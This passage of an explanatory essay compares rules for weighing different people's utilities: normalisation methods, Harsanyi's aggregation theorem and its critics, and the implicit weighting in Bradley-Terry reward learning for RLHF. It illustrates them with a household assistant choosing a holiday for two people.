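where min u is the person's lowest utility and s is a statistic of all their utilities. The assistant then adds up the values of v. Subtracting min u is a convenience that never affects the winner, so the rules differ only in s. In the table, m is the person's mean utility and n is the number of plans.

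| Rule | s | Coast | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one (range) | max u − min u | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1.00 |
| Sum-to-one | Σ (u(x) − min u) | **0.83** | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Max-mean | max u − m | 1.67 | **2.79** | 2.73 |
| Variance | √[(1/n) Σ (u(x) − m)²] | 2.31 | **2.46** | 2.22 |
| Mean absolute difference | average gap between two plans, over all pairs | 1.50 | **1.65** | 1.50 |

The zero-one rule gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. Sen doubted that this was especially fair, and pointed out that it would be just as symmetric to set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Under that second rule, the coast wins in the holiday example. Ana's zero-one utilities add up to 1.2 and Ben's to 1.9, so the second rule shrinks Ben's numbers more. Ben gets the plan he likes least because he is easier to please: he loses influence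 for being nearly as happy in the city as in the mountains.

Now suppose the travel website lists the coast twice, once for each of two identical hotels. Ana's utilities now add up to 2.2, and Ben's still add up to 1.9. The coast's score falls to 0.45, the mountains stay at 0.53, and the city wins with 0.56. With four identical coastal hotels, the mountains win. Each extra copy of Ana's favourite plan increases her total and so reduces her influence. Someone could therefore keep the couple away from the coast by adding more coastal hotels to the list.

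Duplicates also change people's weights under variance and mean absolute difference, but the city would still win under either rule, however many copies of these three plans were added. Duplicates have no effect under zero-one. With three equally weighted plans, mean absolute difference always gives the same result as zero-one, because the three gaps add up to twice the range. With more plans, the results can differ.

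### Equal say

Sen thought the choice between such rules arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) disagree and tentatively defend normalizing by variance. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other. Each theory scores the available actions on its own scale, as each person does, so the mathematics is the same, and they think their arguments bear on both cases.

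Their standard is the principle of equal say, under which theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence over what that person does. They first apply it to cases. Suppose Ana and Ben are comparing ten plans. Ana likes nine equally and hates the tenth, while Ben loves one and is indifferent among the rest. Their preferences are mirror images, so it seems that neither should count for more. But max-mean, which the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned as an equally good alternative to zero-one, gives Ana's numbers nine times the weight of Ben's. Sum-to-one makes the opposite mistake, giving Ben's numbers nine times the weight of Ana's. Zero-one, variance and mean absolute difference give them equal weight.

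Zero-one scaling fails for a different pair of people. Suppose Ana sorts the ten plans into five good ones and five bad ones, with nothing in between, while Ben finds one wonderful, one terrible and the other eight middling. Zero-one scaling gives their scores the same range. Ana's good plans then differ from her bad ones by the full range, while most pairs of plans differ by only half the range, or not at all, on Ben's scores. Variance scaling compensates by giving Ben's scores about 2.2 times the weight of Ana's.

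In a more dramatic case from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Under zero-one, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

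These cases count against max-mean, sum-to-one and zero-one, but they do not settle the choice between variance and closely related methods. MacAskill and colleagues address that choice with two precise definitions of "equal say".

One way to put people's utilities on the same scale uses geometry. With three plans, a person's utilities are the coordinates of a point in space. If someone is indifferent between all the plans, their point lies on the line where the three coordinates are equal, and they have no influence on the result. The further a person's point is from this line, the more influence they have. In the holiday example, Ana's point is (1, 0.2, 0), and the nearest point on the line is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), at a distance of 0.75. Ben's point, (0, 0.9, 1), is 0.78 from the line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so rescaling everybody's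 utilities to the same distance also gives them the same variance. One of Ana's units then counts for 1.04 of Ben's.

But this depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences in each coordinate, as when walking along a grid of streets, equal say requires equalising the average distance from each person's median option. If we count only the largest difference in any coordinate, it requires zero-one normalisation. Straight-line distance is attractive because it treats all directions in the space alike, but MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is not enough to settle which measure to use.

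The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose every plan already has a total score from other people's wishes, and Ana's scores are then added with a tiny weight. She can reverse the order of two plans only if their totals are almost tied, and the larger the difference between her own scores for them, the larger the lead she can overturn. If we know nothing about what the others want, her chance of reversing a pair is proportional to that difference. Averaging the difference over all pairs gives her mean absolute difference, so we should equalise this measure across people if equal say means an equal chance of being decisive.

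However, a decisive vote is worth more to Ana when she cares more about the outcome. Her expected gain from a pair is her chance of reversing the outcome times what she gains if she does. Both are proportional to the gap, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. MacAskill and colleagues find this version more natural, and they prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

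The proof assumes that we don't know other people's wishes, in the sense that any plan is equally likely to be the front runner. This is reasonable for someone designing a voting system for strangers. But the household assistant has a record of Ben's utilities, so equal influence over a random opponent doesn't guarantee equal influence over Ben.

### Which options belong on the list

Before MacAskill and colleagues published their case for variance, they worked on the problem with the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who was more pessimistic. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong (2018) compared the rules on three formal properties and wrote that their work had in a certain sense failed, because they had found no rule that was clearly superior in every way.

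| Rule | Ignores duplicates | Treats mirror images alike | Ignores irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | No | Yes | No |
| Mean absolute difference | No | Yes | No |

To explain the last column, suppose the assistant will learn the colour of the next passing bus before it books. It could then follow a policy such as "the coast if the bus is red, the city if it is blue". The best and worst policies are worth what they were before, but many of the new ones mix good bookings with bad ones and so have values closer to the average. The variance falls, even though nobody cares what colour the bus is. If this happens only in situations that matter to Ana, her influence rises. Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means we can't set aside facts that everyone agrees are irrelevant.

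Zero-one has the best record in the table, yet Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the rules. It depends on the worst possible outcome, which nobody is trying to reach, and Armstrong suspects that this encourages extortion. Armstrong found max-mean the most appealing. The mean is what a randomly chosen policy would achieve and the maximum is what the best one would, so the difference is what a person would gain from a competent agent. In the holiday example, max-mean narrowly favors the city over the mountains.

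We can fix the problem with duplicates by giving each option a probability instead of counting list entries, so that two identical hotels split the probability a single hotel would get. MacAskill and colleagues do this, but we then have to explain where the probabilities come from and which options should have any.

A narrow rule normalises each person's preferences over the options in the decision at hand, while a broad rule normalises them once, over everything the person might ever have to choose between. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two trains to the coast. Ben slightly prefers the later one, but Ana would miss her sister's wedding if she took it. Under a narrow rule, each person's preferred train gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, so the trains tie. With two options, any narrow rule is therefore equivalent to a majority vote. Three friends who compare holidays two at a time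 can then get a Condorcet cycle, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. MacAskill and colleagues prefer broad rules because they avoid these cycles and allow a decision to matter more to one person than to another.

Broad rules let in wishes that have nothing to do with the decision, though. Suppose Ben also dreams of a cruise round the world that the couple could never afford. He would be indifferent between a certain week in the mountains and an even chance of the cruise or the coast, so on his original scale the cruise scores 2. Ana likes the cruise about as much as the city. If the assistant includes the cruise when it applies zero-one, Ben's numbers for the real plans fall by half:

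| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| City | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Mountains | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coast now wins, and Ben gets his least favourite holiday because he had a wish that the assistant was never going to grant. Someone with more modest wishes would have kept more influence.

Variance has the same problem, but the effect depends on how probable the cruise is. If the assistant gives the cruise a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among the three real plans, the city still wins. At 2%, the coast wins. The winner therefore depends on the probability assigned to a holiday the assistant cannot book, and there is no obvious evidence for choosing between 1% and 2%.

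MacAskill and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would start from before learning anything about the world, so that the weights don't shift whenever someone learns something. Different people may start from different probabilities, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that any method of combining people's preferences under uncertainty needs a shared set of probabilities anyway. They also accept that a broad rule is hard to apply, since one would have to know where an option falls among all possible options. They respond that they are describing what makes a decision correct, which need not be something a decision-maker can calculate. The developer of a household assistant, however, needs an actual number to put in the code.

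### A unit from outside

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that zero-one lets far-fetched possibilities determine our behaviour, and suggested making one dollar worth the same on every scale instead. The commenter later decided this would not work for moral uncertainty but still thought it sensible for learning what people value.

Suppose £100 of spending money is worth 0.1 on Ana's scale but only 0.04 on Ben's, because Ben is richer. Getting the coast instead of the mountains is then worth £1,000 to Ana, and getting the mountains instead of the coast is worth £2,500 to Ben. The coast totals £1,000, the city £2,450 and the mountains £2,500. The mountains win because Ben has more money, although they won under none of the five statistical rules.

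Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, give the most general account of units of this kind. They define a unit as a family of changes to the world, such as adding t pounds to everyone's spending money, and call people's utilities comparable if there is one such family for which

u(x with t more units) = u(x) + t

holds for every person and every situation x. The unit can be a far more abstract good than money. What matters is that we can describe the change without mentioning anybody's preferences, and that it raises everybody's number by the same amount.

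This definition is informative because it can fail. People have no common unit if their wishes conflict so much that, in some situation, no change would be good for everyone. But Caradonna and Raines show that one set of preferences can have several valid units, and that the resulting sums can rank the options differently. If an extra day of leave is worth 0.1 to both Ana and Ben, using days as the unit puts the city back in first place. They write that choosing between pounds and days requires further economic or normative considerations. Their result establishes when a planner can consistently treat the numbers as if they were in one unit. They do not claim that comparable utilities measure how strongly people feel.

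Another approach avoids choosing a unit by treating the problem as a negotiation. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get if talks broke down:

(u_Ana(x) − d_Ana) × (u_Ben(x) − d_Ben),

where d is each person's utility if they fail to agree. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner alone. Suppose Ana and Ben would stay at home without an agreement, and each finds this exactly as bad as their least favourite holiday. The coast and the mountains then score 0 and the city scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the city wins.

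The result no longer depends on the units, but it now depends on what happens if talks fail. If Ben can threaten to make Ana's summer miserable enough to bring her down to −2, the city scores 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98 and the mountains score 2 × 1 = 2, so Ben gets the mountains without carrying out the threat. Other bargaining solutions that measure gains from the point of disagreement also depend on where that point is. This may realistically describe what two companies negotiating a contract will agree on. But a developer who wants the assistant to respect both people's wishes would have to exclude threats, and so decide what each person is entitled to if they don't agree.

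### Is equal say a moral premise?

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three claims a developer could be making by adopting a normalisation rule, but don't choose between them. The first is that the rule describes how people's utilities really compare. The second is that the rule treats people fairly even if their utilities really compare differently, for instance because it stops someone with extremely strong preferences from winning every time. The third is that there is no fact about how utilities compare, but the rule is a way to reach an equitable agreement anyway.

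In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman gave the best-known argument for a factual claim of this kind. He held that zero-one follows from what it means to satisfy a preference, with no appeal to fairness. If Ana is at the very top of her ranking, the world is exactly as she wants it, and her preferences cannot be satisfied any further. The same is true of Ben at the top of his. Anyone who says Ben's top is higher is bringing in something other than preference satisfaction, such as a feeling. The same argument applies at the bottom. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so it includes the cruise. It also requires that a person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit.

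Hausman did not recommend the zero-one rule, however. According to Weintraub (1996) in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman argues that the rule is unfair and that a theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, so well-being cannot consist in preference satisfaction. Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for zero-one fail, and that the demand for acceptable comparisons, if correct, could undermine other plausible theories of the good. MacAskill and colleagues reject Hausman's claim that zero-one is the only possible rule, pointing out that there are others. That reply is inadequate, since Hausman claimed that the other rules don't measure preference satisfaction.

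Hausman's claim isn't enough to decide which booking an assistant should make. Even if Ana and Ben are equally satisfied at the top and equally unsatisfied at the bottom, the assistant needs a further premise about what people are owed to conclude that moving Ana from the bottom to the top is no more important than doing the same for Ben.

Equal say supplies such a premise. Neutrality, in the sense of favouring nobody when we don't know whose wishes are stronger, is not enough to defend it, because every rule in the table of five applies the same formula to Ana and Ben. The rules differ in what they equalise, and neutrality does not determine whether that should be people's range, variance or chance of being decisive. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and say that they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has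 any bearing on how theories compare. The objection does not apply to equal say between people, but only because fairness to people is a moral matter.

The premise also has consequences that many people would reject. Suppose Ben would pay at most £1 to go to the mountains instead of the coast, while Ana would pay £1,000 for the reverse. A rule based only on the three holidays would scale up Ben's £1 to count as much as Ana's £1,000. Ben's influence would stay the same however weak his preference became, but if he were equally happy with all three holidays, he would have no influence and Ana would get the coast.

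A broad rule avoids this because it compares Ben's wishes about holidays with his wishes about everything else. It still gives a person who cares mildly about everything as much say over a lifetime as one who cares intensely. That may appeal to people who think of influence as a right, like a vote, but it won't appeal to those who think resources should go where they do the most good. Ana's and Ben's answers about gambles cannot settle this disagreement.

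## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding utilities?

The rules in the last section put Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale so that the assistant could add them. But why should it add them rather than, for example, look after whoever is worse off? Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham or Mill to justify the adding. The best-known justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Unlike the result of d'Aspremont and Gevers, it derives a sum without first assuming that anyone can compare Ana's gains with Ben's.

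### Premises and conclusion

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the theorem with four premises, all about preferences over gambles:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social preference, which here is the ranking the assistant acts on, satisfies them too.
3. If everybody likes one gamble at least as much as another, the social preference ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if somebody strictly prefers it. This is a Pareto condition.
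4. For each person, there are two gambles between which that person has a preference and everybody else is indifferent.

Now pick any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function U for each person and any such function V for the social preference. The theorem states that there are positive weights w and a constant c for which

V(x) = w₁ × U₁(x) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(x) + c

for every gamble x. The fourth premise is technical. Without it the formula still holds, but there may be several sets of weights that fit, and some weights may be negative.

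We can watch the sum appear in the holiday example. Suppose again that the couple might end up staying at home, which each of them finds exactly as bad as their least favourite holiday, so it scores 0 for both. Compare two gambles. The first gives an even chance of the city or home. The second gives a 10% chance of the coast, a 45% chance of the mountains and a 45% chance of home. Ana's expected utility is 0.1 either way, and Ben's is 0.45 either way. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the assistant must be indifferent too. If it scores home as 0, then

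0.5 × V(city) = 0.1 × V(coast) + 0.45 × V(mountains),

and doubling both sides gives

V(city) = 0.2 × V(coast) + 0.9 × V(mountains).

The 0.2 and the 0.9 are Ana's and Ben's own utilities for the city, and the assistant's values for the coast and the mountains are the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a similar argument about two people and some fruit. They trace the additive structure mainly to the laws of probability, which expected utility theory inherits. The Pareto condition lets us replace an outcome in which two people both benefit with a gamble in which they benefit separately.

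People who care about equality may reject that replacement. In the second gamble, one of the couple gets their least favourite holiday whenever they travel, whereas in the first, both get something out of any trip. One could therefore think the first gamble better, even though neither Ana nor Ben does. Critics, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, have also challenged the second premise. If the coast and the mountains are equally good, the premise implies that tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as booking the coast, although the coin toss seems fairer to Ben.

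### The open weights

Even if we accept every premise, the theorem requires only that V(coast) and V(mountains) be larger than V(home). If we set V(home) to 0, V(coast) divided by V(mountains) is w, the exchange rate between Ana's units and Ben's from the last section. Each of the three holidays won there for some value of w, so three assistants could all satisfy Harsanyi's premises and book three different holidays.

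This is easy to miss because the weights can be hidden in the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so we can choose scales with the weights built in. An assistant that counts Ana double can give her scores of 2, 0.4 and 0, then add them to everyone else's. So "social utility is the sum of individual utilities" is true of all three assistants.

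The theorem also allows the weights to change when people's preferences change. Karni and Weymark discuss this as a further gap between the theorem and utilitarianism, which requires fixed weights. If Ben came to like the city slightly less, the assistant could start giving Ana double weight and still satisfy all four premises.

### The Sen-Weymark objection

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in 1977, that Harsanyi's theorem yields "only linearity" and not utilitarianism. John Weymark formalised it in a 1991 chapter, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish two claims in Sen's objection, one about notation and one about welfare, in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015).

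The claim about notation starts from a limit of the uniqueness theorem for von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. The theorem covers only functions that score a gamble by averaging the scores of its outcomes. This property is convenient, but Ana's preferences don't require it. Without it, we can relabel her utilities for all gambles in any way that keeps their order.

Suppose we square them, and do the same for Ben:

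| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total | Ana, squared | Ben, squared | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| City | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The squares still represent their preferences correctly. An even chance of the coast or the mountains had a utility of 0.5 for Ana and now has 0.25, which is still more than the city's 0.04. But to keep booking the city, the assistant now has to rank plans by √a + √b, where a and b are their new utilities. The preferences and bookings are unchanged, but the formula is no longer a sum of utilities.

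The square-root formula also looks like a different moral theory, because it counts raising somebody from 0 to 0.04 as much as raising somebody from 0.64 to 1. If the squares measured welfare, the assistant would be a prioritarian, giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, whereas it would be a utilitarian if the original numbers measured welfare. The theorem's premises don't refer to welfare, so they don't determine which it is.

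Sen's claim about welfare would stand even if everyone agreed to use von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities as notation. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up something, such as happiness, that a person has whether or not any gamble is on offer. Harsanyi never showed that utilities derived from gambles measure it. They might not in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, who both judged the city to be halfway between their worst and best plans, though their choices between gambles gave it utilities of 0.2 and 0.9. Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, holds that utility combines welfare with a person's attitude to risks in welfare. On Dietrich's own measure of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

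### Can welfare and utility come apart?

Harsanyi replied that if we use these numbers to represent people's interests when we choose a policy, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". That doesn't answer Sen, but adding up anything else has a real drawback.

When the numbers come from gaps, the city scores 0.5 for each person. Each of the three holidays then totals 1, and home totals 0. Suppose the assistant must choose between a 52% chance of the city, with home otherwise, and the earlier gamble on the coast, the mountains or home. Ana prefers the city gamble, by 0.104 to 0.1, and so does Ben, by 0.468 to 0.45. But on the gap scale the city gamble has an expected total of only 0.52, against 0.55 for the earlier gamble. An assistant that maximises this expected total would choose the earlier gamble against both people's preferences, even though it is meant to respect their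 wishes.

Fleurbaey and Mongin build their defence of Harsanyi on a conflict of this kind. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare numbers, whatever the source of those numbers. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes must then also match a weighted sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent their preferences over gambles. If outcomes vary continuously and people's welfare can vary independently, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's welfare number is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

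The argument depends mostly on the supposition that the ranking can be extended. The ranking given by the gap numbers can't be, because it ties the three holidays, whereas any social preference that meets Harsanyi's conditions and ties the coast with the mountains must put the city above both. A defender of gap numbers would have to reject either the Pareto condition for gambles or expected utility for the social preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that there are serious arguments against both. Their theorem makes the choice clearer, since a utilitarian who keeps both conditions can't also insist that welfare has a different scale from utility. They acknowledge that it doesn't justify equal weights.

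Greaves thinks the dispute about welfare is mostly about what "well-being" means. Suppose someone moving cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. On Greaves's account, "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another, and even that £100 helps a poor person more than a rich one, but their usage didn't fix an exact scale. Harsanyi could therefore stipulate one and still be talking about well-being, and show that weighted utilitarianism is true on that scale if his premises are true.

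One could instead build a scale by counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or by using some quantity in the brain on which happiness turns out to depend. Greaves sees no particular reason why such scales should match how much a change matters to somebody, while a scale built from evaluations of gambles has at least some connection to that. Greaves also rejects Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach because it treats independent welfare numbers as something we already understand.

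This seems a good defence of Harsanyi against the charge of confusion. Once a developer accepts the premises, calling the result utilitarian doesn't change any booking. But the developer may have started with something else, such as Ana's and Ben's ratings or their judgements about gaps. Those numbers have their own meaning, however rough, and Harsanyi's theorem is no reason to add them. Greaves also concedes the point about weights, but sets it aside.

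### Relative utilitarianism

Weymark, who had formalised the objection, later worked with Karni on a way round it. They defend relative utilitarianism, which adds up zero-one utilities, by openly making a normative judgement about strength of preference. They measure how strongly a person prefers one gamble to another by how much the preferred gamble raises the probability of that person's best outcome. For Ana, the step from the mountains to the city therefore has a strength of 0.2.

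They then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. If two people disagree about a pair of gambles, their preferences are equally strong, and everybody else is indifferent, then the social preference must rank the gambles equally. Ana prefers the coast to the mountains with strength 1, and Ben prefers the mountains to the coast with strength 1, so the assistant must give the two plans the same value. This makes the weights equal, and the city scores highest, with 1.1.

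In general, if both strengths are d, indifference requires w₁ × d − w₂ × d = 0, so the two weights are equal. The fourth premise guarantees that every pair of people has some conflict of this kind, so everyone's weight is equal and relative utilitarianism is the only rule left.

Karni and Weymark ask why we should measure strength in this way instead of using a square root for one person and a cube for another. They answer that differences in probability are a natural measure, that they make the calculations simple, and that two equally strong claims remain equally strong when we mix the same chances into both options. They call all three arguments contentious. The zero-one scale relies on a postulate that the economist Lionel Robbins discussed in 1938, that people have equal capacity for satisfaction. Robbins thought this postulate rested on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration.

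The Sen-Weymark objection doesn't work against a premise that nobody claims to have derived from preferences. Critics now have to explain why some other measure of strength would be fairer. They can point out that if there is a fact about how much Ana and Ben each gain from a holiday, the zero-one scale will probably misstate it. Karni and Weymark accept this, because they don't think differences in capacity should affect how much a person counts. They also note that adding an option that becomes one person's favourite can reverse the ranking of the other options, as the cruise did, and they don't claim to have given a compelling case for using the rule.

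Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo derive the comparison from the planner's choices instead. A planner who is indifferent between the coast and the mountains reveals that they are willing to trade Ana's zero-one utility for Ben's one for one. This method is useful for finding out how an existing assistant compares people's utilities, but it doesn't justify the comparison.

### Harsanyi in the alignment literature

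The theorem now appears in work on training language models. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite it to justify using the average utility of a population of users as the target for a reward model. They list Harsanyi's premises, add that the social preference must treat users symmetrically, and conclude that adding up utilities is "justified under widely accepted axioms".

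The theorem is relevant because a language model picks its answers partly at random, so its users face gambles over answers. If the preferences of the users and the developer satisfy the theorem's premises, the developer must rank these gambles by a weighted sum of the users' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. This rules out, for example, maximising the utility of the worst-off user or the product of everybody's gains.

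But Aouad and colleagues say in a footnote that their utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem requires utilities defined over gambles. They model users' choices between pairs of answers, and assume that the chance of choosing an answer rises with its utility advantage along the same curve for every user. An advantage of 1 means that a user picks the answer about 73% of the time, and an advantage of 3 means about 95%. Differences in these utilities therefore reflect how consistently a user chooses one answer over another. The utilities might agree with those derived from the same user's choices between gambles, but Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to expect that.

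Symmetry doesn't determine the weights either. For the three holidays, all five normalisation rules in the last section are symmetric and satisfy Harsanyi's premises, but they don't all select the same holiday. Symmetry leads to a plain average only after somebody has decided when two users' preferences are equally strong.

None of this affects the paper's mathematical result, which gives conditions under which its method, the sign estimator, ranks answers by average utility. The paper uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the objective. For that justification to work, a developer would need evidence about users' preferences over gambles and a premise that supports weighting users equally, as Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom does.

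## How reward learning weighs people against each other

Developers train a reward model by collecting people's choices between pairs of answers and fitting a single score to all of them. They rarely ask anyone about gambles, and they don't pick a normalisation rule. When people disagree, the fit has to give each of them some amount of influence, so it contains a rule for weighing them even if nobody intended one. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in machine learning generally, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

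### The Bradley-Terry model and its unit

Most reward learning relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score r and sets the chance that somebody picks x over y at

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ is the curve from the last section, on which a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula also works backwards, from choices to scores. If Ana picks the coast over the mountains 73% of the time, the gap between her two scores is the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

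We can add 5 to all of Ana's scores without changing any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. But we can't double them, because the model would then predict that she picks the coast 88% of the time. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if any scores fit the choice rates exactly, and comparisons link all the options, those scores are unique up to an added constant. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility leaves both the zero and the unit open, so Bradley-Terry scores seem to give Ana and Ben a shared unit that gambles couldn't provide.

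The unit comes from noise. In the usual derivation, Ana's utility for each plan wobbles a little every time she chooses, and she picks whichever plan is higher at that moment. If s is the typical size of the wobble, then

P(x over y) = σ((u(x) − u(y)) / s).

Her choices reveal u divided by s, and never u on its own. Reward learning sets s to 1 for everybody.

Suppose Ana picks her favourite plan, the coast, over her least favourite 73% of the time, and Ben picks his favourite, the mountains, over his least favourite 95% of the time. If their choices are equally noisy, Ben wants the mountains three times as much as Ana wants the coast. But the same answers would fit if they cared equally and Ben's choices were a third as noisy as Ana's. Asking them both the same question a thousand more times would give the developer more precise percentages, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

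Suppose also that the city sits where it did before, a fifth of the way up Ana's scale and nine tenths of the way up Ben's. Their scores are then:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| City | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mountains | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The city won when Ana and Ben both had a range of 1. Now the mountains win, because Ben's answers are more consistent than Ana's. He might be more consistent because he cares more, or because he answered over breakfast while Ana answered on a crowded train.

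### Should finer discrimination earn more weight?

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed essentially the same unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists define a just noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1 units, for everybody, so adding up people's scores amounts to adding up their just noticeable differences. Ben's best and worst plans are 2.7 just noticeable differences apart and Ana's are only 0.9 apart, so by the usual threshold she has no noticeable preference among the three holidays.

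Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive Edgeworth's proposal from an axiom they call Consistency. In their model, each person receives their own bundle of goods. Each person's preferences form a semiorder, like Ana's between hotels near the beach, with a threshold δᵢ for person i. Society's ranking of allocations is also a semiorder, with a threshold δ₀. Consistency requires that when two allocations differ only in what one person gets, society strictly prefers one to the other exactly when that person does.

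It follows that society's utility is

u₀ = c + δ₀ × (u₁/δ₁ + … + uₙ/δₙ)

for any set of allocations between which each person's utility changes by whole numbers of thresholds. To see why, suppose we slowly improve Ana's bundle and leave everyone else's alone. The improvement starts to matter to society at exactly the point where she notices it, so one of her thresholds must be worth one of society's. The same is true of Ben, so one of Ana's thresholds is worth one of his.

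The axiom does two jobs. It requires society to side with a person whose preference is strict and conflicts with nobody else's interests, which few people would dispute. It also forbids society from caring about a difference that the person can't notice, and the equal weights depend on this. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that without the second requirement, society could give some people's thresholds extra weight, or combine utilities in a way that isn't a sum. They sum up their principle as "one person, one jnd". (The axiom also doesn't cover a shared holiday directly, since every booking affects both Ana and Ben. A developer would have to find the exchange rate using things only one of them gets, and then assume that it carries over.)

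Two examples make the principle attractive. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver might not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. A dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day, which supports progressive taxation.

Argenziano and Gilboa also give a case against Edgeworth's rule. A connoisseur and another person are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur can perceive many steps of quality between them and the other person can't, so under Edgeworth's rule the connoisseur gets the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa think this seems unfair because the connoisseur may have acquired a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. They reply that society should look further ahead. If the other person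 can learn to appreciate wine, it may be worth giving that person some of the better bottle now, because they will notice more later.

That reply works for wine, but it doesn't help somebody whose choices will always be noisy. Consistency can also come apart from how much is at stake. Ben might choose an aisle seat 99 times out of 100 and hardly mind when he gets the window. Someone choosing between two treatments for a serious illness may change their mind every hour, and it would be odd to conclude that they care less about their treatment than Ben does about his seat. (The model would conclude only that the two treatments are close in value to them, which may be true. But it could also be that they can't tell which is better.)

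Argenziano and Gilboa hold that choices alone make it meaningful to compare Ana's gain with Ben's, since we can observe thresholds. They add that a society could still decide to give more weight to the person with the smaller gain. So we can establish from the evidence how many just noticeable differences each person gains, but giving those differences equal weight is still a value judgment.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

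Standard RLHF doesn't estimate Ana's and Ben's scores separately. It puts everyone's choices into one pool, usually without recording who made which, and fits the Bradley-Terry model as if they all came from one person. If Ana and Ben answer equally often, the pool contains these rates:

| Choice | Ana | Ben | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast over city | 69% | 6% | 38% |
| Coast over mountains | 73% | 5% | 39% |
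| City over mountains | 55% | 43% | 49% |

On average, the coast wins 38% of its comparisons, the mountains win 56% and the city wins just under 56%. The fitted scores are in the same order, with the coast at 0, the city at about 0.47 and the mountains at about 0.49, so the assistant books the mountains.

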